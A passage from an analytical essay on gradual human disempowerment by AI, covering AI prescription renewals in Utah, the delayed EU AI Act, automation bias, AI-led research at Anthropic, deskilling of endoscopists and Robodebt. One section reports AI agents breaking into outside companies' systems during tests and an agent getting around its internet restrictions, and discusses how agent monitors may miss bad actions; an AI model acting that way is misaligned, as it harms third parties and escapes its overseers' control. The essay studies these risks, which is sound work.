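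Road safety rules also have a narrow purpose, which is to keep cars from hitting people. A company that meets them may replace as many drivers as it likes. Gradual disempowerment can result from AI that does its job well, and these rules will eventually allow such AI on the road.

### Prescriptions in Utah

American states normally allow only licensed people to prescribe drugs. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that most of their laws assume the prescriber is human. In January 2026 Utah announced that a company called Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state would not enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it kept to a contract with safety and privacy terms. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports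 that 192 drugs are eligible.

Federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and asked the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal in the first phase. It also pointed out that the AI may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports.

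The waiver is a useful test because it changed the rule without requiring any change to the model. If the licensing law had been the only obstacle, Doctronic's system could have started working alone immediately. Five months later, doctors were still checking everything. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of 100 requests, the AI on its own would have renewed about 66 with a doctor's agreement and six or seven against a doctor's judgment. It sent the other 28 to a doctor.

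These figures come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been inclined to agree. A doctor who disagreed could also have been wrong. Still, the result is far from the 99.2% agreement the company had earlier reported to regulators from 500 urgent care cases. The state has started an independent review.

The law was therefore one obstacle, and reliability, or at least the need to prove it, was another. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a plan in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI handles that class alone. If all 250 were correct, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. At a 9% disagreement rate, doctors would dispute about 22 of the 250, and somebody would have to decide whether that was too many.

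Liability did not stop the pilot. Doctronic bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. This partly answers the objection that nobody can punish software, since an insurer that has to pay for mistakes has a reason to examine the system closely. But insurance also turns the risk of a wrong prescription into a regular expense, so if the AI is reliable enough, the premium will be low and liability will hardly slow adoption.

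Doctronic's pilot in Utah could go ahead because one state office agreed not to enforce the state's professional rule. When it began, the company's founders were also talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. A company can start where the rules are loosest and use its results there to persuade other states. Some states are moving the other way, with laws to ensure that only humans hold professional licences. Utah's waiver is so far a small exception to its rule. It lasts between one and three years, and patients have to confirm that they are in the state.

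### Europe's postponed duties

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of strict limits on high-risk uses. The Act's duties cover AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing, among other areas, and the main set was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

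This supports Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI to develop faster than regulators can respond. The main duties will take effect more than five years after the release of ChatGPT. Kulveit and colleagues also note that AI companies have an incentive to resist rules that would reduce their future profits. Everyone affected by a costly rule has a reason to avoid it. They can lobby for a delay, move to a place with looser rules, or describe a product that makes decisions as one that only gives advice.

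Postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI leaves many other limits in place. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors have to follow strict rules whether or not they use AI. A European hospital that harms a patient is still responsible, even if the Act's duties haven't started. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the rules for high-risk AI may be too heavy, and cite credible concerns about "runaway bureaucracy". On that view, a delay could correct a mistake rather than show that governments can't keep up.

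The delay could test another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. In 2025 they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. If they are right, European employers and banks should hand few important decisions to AI in the extra 16 months, which would suggest that regulation had not been the main limit on these uses. A sudden rise in these uses would suggest that regulation had been the main limit. The test would be imperfect, because a bank may not want to build a system in 2026 that it would have to redesign in 2027.

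### What a human signature protects

In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to dismiss someone. It is too early to tell whether the ban works, but its obvious weakness is that a manager can formally make the decision without any independent reason for it. For example, software might rank 400 warehouse workers and recommend dismissing 20, and a manager might read the list, recognise none of the names and sign it. The Toronto bus drivers' contract requires more, because someone has to review the footage before the company can discipline a driver.

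The FDA uses the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. The agency thinks the bias is worse in emergencies, when there is less time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute.

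Better evidence comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
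|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These radiologists were all free to reject the suggestion and were used to reading mammograms, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Real systems might make errors less often than the 30% in the experiment, or make different kinds of errors, so the figures don't predict how many patients a hospital would misdiagnose. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, because reviewers would have less reason to expect them.

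Experience clearly helped, so if hospitals trained fewer radiologists, this safeguard would weaken even though the law stayed the same.

Cost can also limit review. Doctronic initially charged $4 for a prescription renewal. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, that would pay for 96 seconds of a doctor's time. A company could keep a doctor in the process at that price only if she worked very quickly or checked very few cases. If a law requires her signature but doesn't protect her time, her access to information or her power to refuse, the company is free to save money by limiting all three.

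Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem in government, where oversight boards could survive but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy. Reviewing those systems might depend on more AI.

The first months in Utah looked better than this, since the doctors rejected about one in eleven of the AI's recommendations. But a low rejection rate later could mean either that the AI had improved or that the doctors had stopped checking.

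### Car crashes and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that safety rules work better for transport than for social media, partly because a crash is easier to trace to a product. A crash also damages a company's reputation immediately, and transport has had safety standards for more than a century.

A comparison with a government ministry that gradually hands its decisions to AI shows where slow failure fits.

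| | Car crash | Social media feed | Ministry that relies on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | An injured person | Many users, often slightly | Most citizens, each losing a little influence |
| Tracing the cause | Usually straightforward | Researchers still disagree | Difficult, since each decision may look reasonable |
| Standard to judge it by | Long-established safety standards | Few agreed standards | No agreed measure of lost influence |

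Slow failure mostly resembles social media, but it is harder to regulate in one way. Critics of social media can point to users who seem worse off, whereas an AI that replaced a ministry's officials might serve each citizen better, by processing claims faster and making fewer mistakes. The public would still lose officials who might have questioned a bad policy, but nobody could sue over that loss.

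Parts of the process do resemble transport, in that people who are harmed can point to a particular decision. A patient may get the wrong drug, a worker may lose her job because of a faulty score, or a family's benefits may stop by mistake. Courts and regulators can slow AI down in these cases, and they may force organisations to keep people who can correct it. But this protects people against errors, so courts and regulators will allow more automation as errors become rarer.

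The history of safety regulation gives some reason for hope. In the early decades of the car, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety. Companies that ran steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants also competed for a time by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this competition ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of the harm they caused. Legislators could try to do the same for dependence on AI, but they would first have to decide how to measure it and who should pay. Until they do, the law will probably slow AI most in clinics and on roads, where people would notice a failure anyway, and least in the drafting, advice and administration through which institutions could lose control without any visible accident.

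## How fast governments, armed forces and AI developers are adopting

AI developers are the pivotal institutions most likely to hand over their central work to AI quickly. They write software, face few rules about how they do it and can use their best models before customers can. Their choices also have wider effects than those of most institutions, because other organisations build on their models.

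### Who writes the code

The most quoted measure is the share of code that AI writes. Google self-reported a share of 75% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also a self-report, says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Such figures vary with what a company counts. Fortune (2026) reported that in January an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of code company-wide, while the engineer Boris Cherny said it wrote all of his. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experiments. The 80% covers only lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. It may be too low, since the tracing misses some of Claude's work and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand.

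Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Nor does the share of lines tell us who decides what a program should do.

### From writing code to leading research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who directs the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3. Anthropic stresses that Claude was not fully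 autonomous in any area it measured.

An incident described by Anthropic illustrates what leading means. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude chose every step of the investigation, trying one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

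The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records, and no other developer publishes a comparable figure yet. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A small change in where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4 could reclassify a lot of work. Even so, unless the raters changed their standards, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to dismiss.

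Humans still mostly choose what to work on, though Anthropic has some evidence that Claude is improving at it. Researchers at the company found 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had made a poor choice. They showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the human's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The human's choices were easier to beat than usual because the researchers had selected poor ones. In the same test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

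In another experiment, Claude-based agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

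### An outside look at Anthropic

Anthropic sells Claude and in November 2026 was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its account of its own progress needs an independent check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October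 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's staff thought AI had helped them much more than this. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. The 12 and the 1.9 also have different baselines, since the 12 is relative to having no AI and the 1.9 is relative to a period when staff already used Claude. Bottlenecks elsewhere in the company could explain some of the difference too.

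METR found that people at Anthropic mainly used AI as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. This fits the index, where collaboration is still much more common than leadership.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

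Anthropic is a useful case in the dispute over what limits the pace of adoption. Its staff wanted to use AI, the company owned the models, and no regulator had to approve a change in how it wrote code. With these advantages, the work that Claude led grew very quickly as new models arrived. This fits Patel's view that institutions adopt AI soon after it can do the work. But the company also changed its procedures during those months, for example by adding automated code review, so better models don't account for all of the growth. The experience of a software company that builds AI may also be a poor guide to places where work is harder to check.

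### People as the slow step

By 2026, human attention seemed to be the scarcest resource at Anthropic. An internal study published in October found that the combined working hours of its AI agents passed those of its employees in March. By August, agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news article, notes that these hours count computing and tool use, not useful output.

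Agents also spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person to answer a question, approve a step or give more instructions. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions would have taken more than half the working week.

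This waiting is part of human control, but Anthropic loses more from each idle agent as the agents become more capable. It could recover the time by letting agents continue without an answer. The software company that He and colleagues studied similarly dealt with its backlog of code by having people review less of it.

Automated checks have already taken over much of the supervision at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and a separate system later reviews what the agents did.

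| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Decisions screened in August | More than 1 billion |
| Decisions blocked | About 1 in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 |
| Records of agents' work flagged afterwards | About 100,000 a week |
| Cases passed to a person | About 50 a week |

The monitoring system flags one or two records in every thousand. It flags 100,000 a week, so the weekly total is 50 to 100 million. Through this system, humans see about one record in every one to two million. Engineers see many more while directing their own agents, but no company could have people read every record. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of monitoring.

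Whether it amounts to effective human control depends on what the monitor misses. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents nearly always behave well or that the monitor nearly always lets bad actions through. Anthropic could show which is true by having agents deliberately attempt forbidden actions and publishing the share the monitor caught.

Understanding can fade even when monitoring works. In an internal discussion, one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single remark, but someone who no longer follows the work will find it hard to question a decision, even with full authority to reverse it.

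Beginners, who might learn to check this work in future, also fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. The company was growing and reorganising at the same time, so the study can't show that AI caused the fall.

### Whether a heavy user can still stop

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI disclosed the pause in a post about automating its own research. Anthropic, whose models had also broken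 into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence that people still had control. People at both companies decided to halt valuable work, and it halted. Both companies were in an expensive race, but competitors did not force them to continue, at least for a few weeks.

However, engineers who pause training of the next model can still write code with the current one, so a pause doesn't show whether a developer depends on AI. To find that out, we would have to see what happened when the developer took AI agents away from its own staff.

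OpenAI came closer to that in September. An agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a pause in all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and in their use with tools. Agents need tools for most of their work, so the pause limited the models' use as well as their development. But it covered only the most capable models, so staff could presumably fall back on older ones. If OpenAI published how much its ordinary work slowed during those weeks, that would be better evidence of dependence than any survey of use.

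The pauses also followed visible accidents, with a victim in the first case and a clear breach of the rules in the second. Gradual disempowerment might never cause such an accident. If a developer's agents kept doing better work while its staff understood less and less of it, no single event would prompt the developer to pause.

A longer halt would be harder for commercial reasons. On 12 September Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports this call alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, so its acceleration contradicts Amodei's call less than it appears to. It argues that a company could pause alone immediately, but that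 this would mostly change which company leads.

That reasoning closely matches Critch's story about company boards, in which each board wants all boards to keep their oversight but can't arrange it. Anthropic adds that training is much easier to hide than missile silos, so companies would need new ways to check on one another. Until they have them, the industry may be unable to stop even if each developer could. A government could resolve this by imposing rules on every developer in its country, but President Trump rejected new rules after Amodei's essay, and only an agreement between governments could bind developers everywhere.

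The group of people who can stop these systems is also very small. Anthropic invited METR in and decided which of METR's findings the public could check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also concluded that the public version of the risk report understated how much development was speeding up. If outsiders learn about such changes months later, and only because a company let someone look, executives may hold nearly all the effective control.

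### How far this applies to ministries, armies and courts

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Building frontier models now looks like an exception, since its mistakes have affected outside companies and its products reach millions of people. But it is an unusual one, because engineers can run a program thousands of times before anyone depends on it, and the limits on adoption speed that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come largely from work that nobody can test this way. People also still took part in every area of work that Anthropic measured. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that organisations extend trust gradually, but it may only mean that Claude couldn't yet do the work alone.

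They expect caution where regulation is strict. AI developers are hardly regulated, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Their speed therefore shows that a pivotal institution can adopt quickly, but not that a heavily regulated one would.

None of the figures above comes from a ministry, an army or a court, so they can't be assumed to apply to those institutions. Some differences suggest that governments will adopt AI more slowly. Ministries can't keep retrying a regulation until it works, and armies can't learn from repeated failures in battle without causing harm. Most public bodies also have to buy their models from outside suppliers, so they start later.

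Other differences point the opposite way. At Anthropic, a bad line of code may crash a training job within minutes, and somebody has to fix it, while a mistaken sentence in a policy paper may cause no visible trouble for years. Officials who never see an AI system's errors have little reason to stop relying on it, so caution based on experience could be weakest in the kind of work that governments do most.

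Adoption figures for public bodies are especially easy to misread. A survey would show full adoption in an army that gave every soldier a chatbot for writing emails. It would show almost no adoption in an army that used AI only in a small office that recommends targets, even if commanders approved nearly every recommendation within seconds.

A judge who uses AI to transcribe court hearings still decides the case herself, but if she signs an AI-drafted ruling without reading the case file, she has handed the decision to the AI. The most useful records would therefore show how often officials, commanders and judges reject AI proposals, how long they spend on each one before accepting it, and whether they can still do the work without AI.

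## Whether slow adoption leaves time to correct course

Suppose a benefits agency takes twenty years instead of two to hand its decisions to AI. The extra years protect citizens only if somebody notices that citizens are losing influence over the agency while it can still return decisions to people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies can build the capacity to notice and respond in time. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene today, but fear that disempowerment would weaken the usual ways of correcting mistakes.

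### The case for resilience

Governments can try to estimate a technology's risks in advance, restrict it as a precaution, or make people pay for the harm it causes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer that societies build *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it occurs, an approach they take from Marchant and Stevens. They argue that it is too hard to identify AI's risks before people use it, and that liability works poorly when nobody can be sure what caused the harm. Resilience still takes preparation. For example, a hospital can cope without its software for a day only if it has already trained staff to work without it.

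Slow adoption suits this approach because harms appear in some places before others. If one county's software wrongly cuts families off from benefits, other counties can learn from the mistake before they buy the same product. After the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators similarly learned from the event and made it easier to halt trading. Kulveit and colleagues agree that societies learn, citing how people have slowly become more aware of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. But they worry that AI could change culture too quickly for people to develop such defences.

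Narayanan and Kapoor expect some policies to help however AI develops, including transparency rules, AI literacy, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They are more cautious about promoting competition, releasing models openly and dividing regulation among several bodies, because these steps could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

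Competition between suppliers would let a ministry replace a bad model with a better one, but it would do much less to help the ministry replace AI with people, since every supplier would be selling AI.

Incident reports have a similar limit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news stories, which are selective. Journalists may report that a chatbot gives illegal advice, but they are less likely to report that officials have stopped questioning one that gives good advice.

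A government could also lose control by adopting AI slowly. People already ask chatbots about complicated tax and welfare rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments move too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability.

### Why going back gets more expensive

An organisation's past choices can make some of its present options much more expensive, which is known as *path dependence*. Imagine an office that gradually replaces its 100 caseworkers with software. Recruiting and training one new caseworker costs $20,000 when plenty of experienced colleagues can teach her. As they leave, training takes longer, so assume that the cost is $20,000 divided by the share of experienced staff who remain. If the office has replaced a share *u* of its staff, the total cost of going back is:

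100*u* × $20,000 / (1 − *u*)

| Share of staff replaced | Cost of each new caseworker | Total cost of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22,000 | $0.2 million |
| 50% | $40,000 | $2 million |
| 60% | $50,000 | $3 million |
| 90% | $200,000 | $18 million |

If the office would pay at most $3 million to go back, it can do so until it has replaced 60% of its staff. It would reach that point in five years if it replaced 12 caseworkers a year, and in twenty years if it replaced three. If people took ten years to notice the problem, agree on what to do and act, the slower office could still correct course, but the faster one would be too late.

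Slow adoption helps most when correction takes a fixed amount of time, as elections and court cases roughly do. It helps less if gradual change is harder to notice. If an office hands its claims decisions to AI quickly, many people will remember how it used to treat claimants. If the handover takes twenty years, most of those people will have retired, and training replacements will cost more without them.

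The $3 million could shrink too. If the software pays claims faster and makes fewer mistakes, few voters will want to spend anything on going back. Those who profit from it will also defend it, as the tobacco industry defended cigarettes. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices.

Past recoveries may also be a poor guide. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have seized property and revoked rights before, but that every such system still relied on people. They say, for example, that autocratic governments' need for educated citizens helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later. A government that could get the skills it needs from AI would face less pressure to democratize, so change might have to come through the kind of conflict Jedlička expects.

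### The Polish and Norwegian endoscopists

Going back also depends on whether the people who remain can still do the work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software was on some days and off on others after its introduction, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of 795 such examinations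 before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the centres had also become busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so they took more patients from their waiting lists and almost doubled their number of examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Busier doctors may have hurried. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those initial rates were unusually high by chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

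Even with AI, doctors at these centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had the software. The difference could be due to chance, but if AI had made up for lost skill, the assisted rate should have been at least as high as before. The doctors also still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so it seems unlikely that they forgot a skill they had practised for decades. They may have paid less attention instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such software become less motivated and focused when they work without it. A missed growth is just as harmful to the patient either way, but attention is probably easier to restore than skill.

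In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
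|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because doctors there were still using AI on other days. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others that found no decline in unassisted detection, though the doctors' growing experience could have hidden one.

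This is only partly reassuring. AI had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. On average, less than a year separated their examinations before AI from those after it. The results are also too uncertain to rule out a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that does not include the Norwegian trial, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs further testing.

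### Losing a skill and never learning it

People can become worse at unaided work very quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. But losing a helpful tool may have discouraged them only briefly, and they may have been fine the next day.

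*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly says that several recent experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also cites a study by Karny and others that found no later decline. In the logic puzzles described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once they could no longer get it. But participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker players may have asked more.

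The evidence about learners may matter more for gradual disempowerment. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. The experiment had only 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026). In a much larger study, Strömberg and others followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that AI raised their homework scores but lowered their scores in closed-book exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

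*AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that when trained people lose a skill, letting them practise it again is, in principle, a simple remedy. The loss is also easy to detect by comparison with their earlier test results. But a beginner who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare with, and she needs an experienced person to teach her. An institution could therefore seem safe for years because its senior staff can still work without AI, then lose that ability as they retire.

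Whether people lose skills also depends on how they use AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that assistants which guide users instead of giving them answers can prevent skill loss, though nobody had yet shown that their users learn more than people without AI. But employers that want work done quickly have little reason to choose an assistant that makes staff work out the answers themselves.

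### What makes AI easy to remove

An endoscopy unit at Stanford gave up AI without much difficulty after trying detection software for three months. Zhou writes that her unit found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The staff were still discussing whether to use such a system.

Several things made this easy. The software only marked possible growths on a screen, so the unit still employed every doctor who could do the work, which is equivalent to the caseworkers' office replacing none of its staff. The unit also tracked each doctor's detection rate and could see that it gained nothing from the AI.

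A company that has dismissed its customer service staff will find it harder to go back. Its former employees may have found other jobs. On top of wages, it has to pay to recruit and train new people, perhaps while still paying for the software. The full cost also includes broken contracts and customers who left in the meantime. Even then, hiring restores human control only if the new staff can overrule the software. The company might hire fifty people to calm angry customers while the software still decides who gets a refund.

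### Measuring human influence

People can correct a loss of influence sooner if they can measure it. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, some of which would be much easier to measure than others.

| Area | Indicator | What measuring it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers' share of GDP | Existing national accounts |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | A way to separate income from AI from other profits |
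| Economy | Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Companies' internal records |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Samples of popular works, and a rule for those made jointly |
| Culture | How many people have close relationships with AI, and how close | Repeated surveys |
| Culture | AI's ability to persuade people | Controlled experiments |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Software that analyses published laws |
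| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Disclosure by governments, some of it about secret work |
| Politics | Whether democratic procedures still change outcomes | Long comparisons of what voters want and what governments do |

Researchers have measured a few of these already. Workers' share of GDP in the United States has been stable for more than a century. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in experiments. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads partly measures who makes decisions at one company.

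The indicators that are easiest to measure may be the last to show that people are losing influence. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise before they collapse, so workers' share of GDP could look healthy while firms were preparing to replace them. That share would hardly change if AI took over an army's decisions. The complexity of legislation is also an imperfect indicator, because laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a short, readable law could still have been written by an AI that no legislator questioned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies lack an outside reference point for many of these measures, and that nobody knows at what level the loss of influence becomes critical.

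None of these indicators directly measures whether an institution could go back to working without AI. An institution could test this by switching AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did for their trial, and comparing how well people worked with and without it. This would also give staff practice at working without AI. But it would cost money, and a bank that did it when its competitors didn't would be at a disadvantage, so a regulator would probably have to require it of every bank.

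## The capability level at which slow failure would begin

A benefits office that has replaced most of its caseworkers may be unable to work without its software, whether that is a frontier model or a few lines of arithmetic. How capable AI must be for slow failure to begin therefore depends on what counts as the beginning. Very simple programs are enough if it begins when an institution acts on software that the people affected can't effectively question, but AI has to do nearly everything people do if it begins when governments and employers stop needing people. Because capability grows while institutions wait, an institution that adopts late may come to depend on a far more capable system than one that adopts early.

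### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Its software compared records of each person's fortnightly welfare payments with records of their earnings for the whole tax year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that the program spread the annual earnings evenly across the fortnights to work out whether the agency had overpaid someone.

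Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000. The method works for people with steady incomes, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often don't have a steady income. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system.

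According to a comparison reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the department's compliance officers used to examine a person's file and could use legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department could act on the tax figure even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients had to supply details that contradicted the figure, or face a debt and possibly an automatic 10% penalty. The woman in the example would have had to prove when in the year she earned her money, probably with old payslips from an employer she had left. She could still object, but no official was responsible for checking her case before the demand went out.

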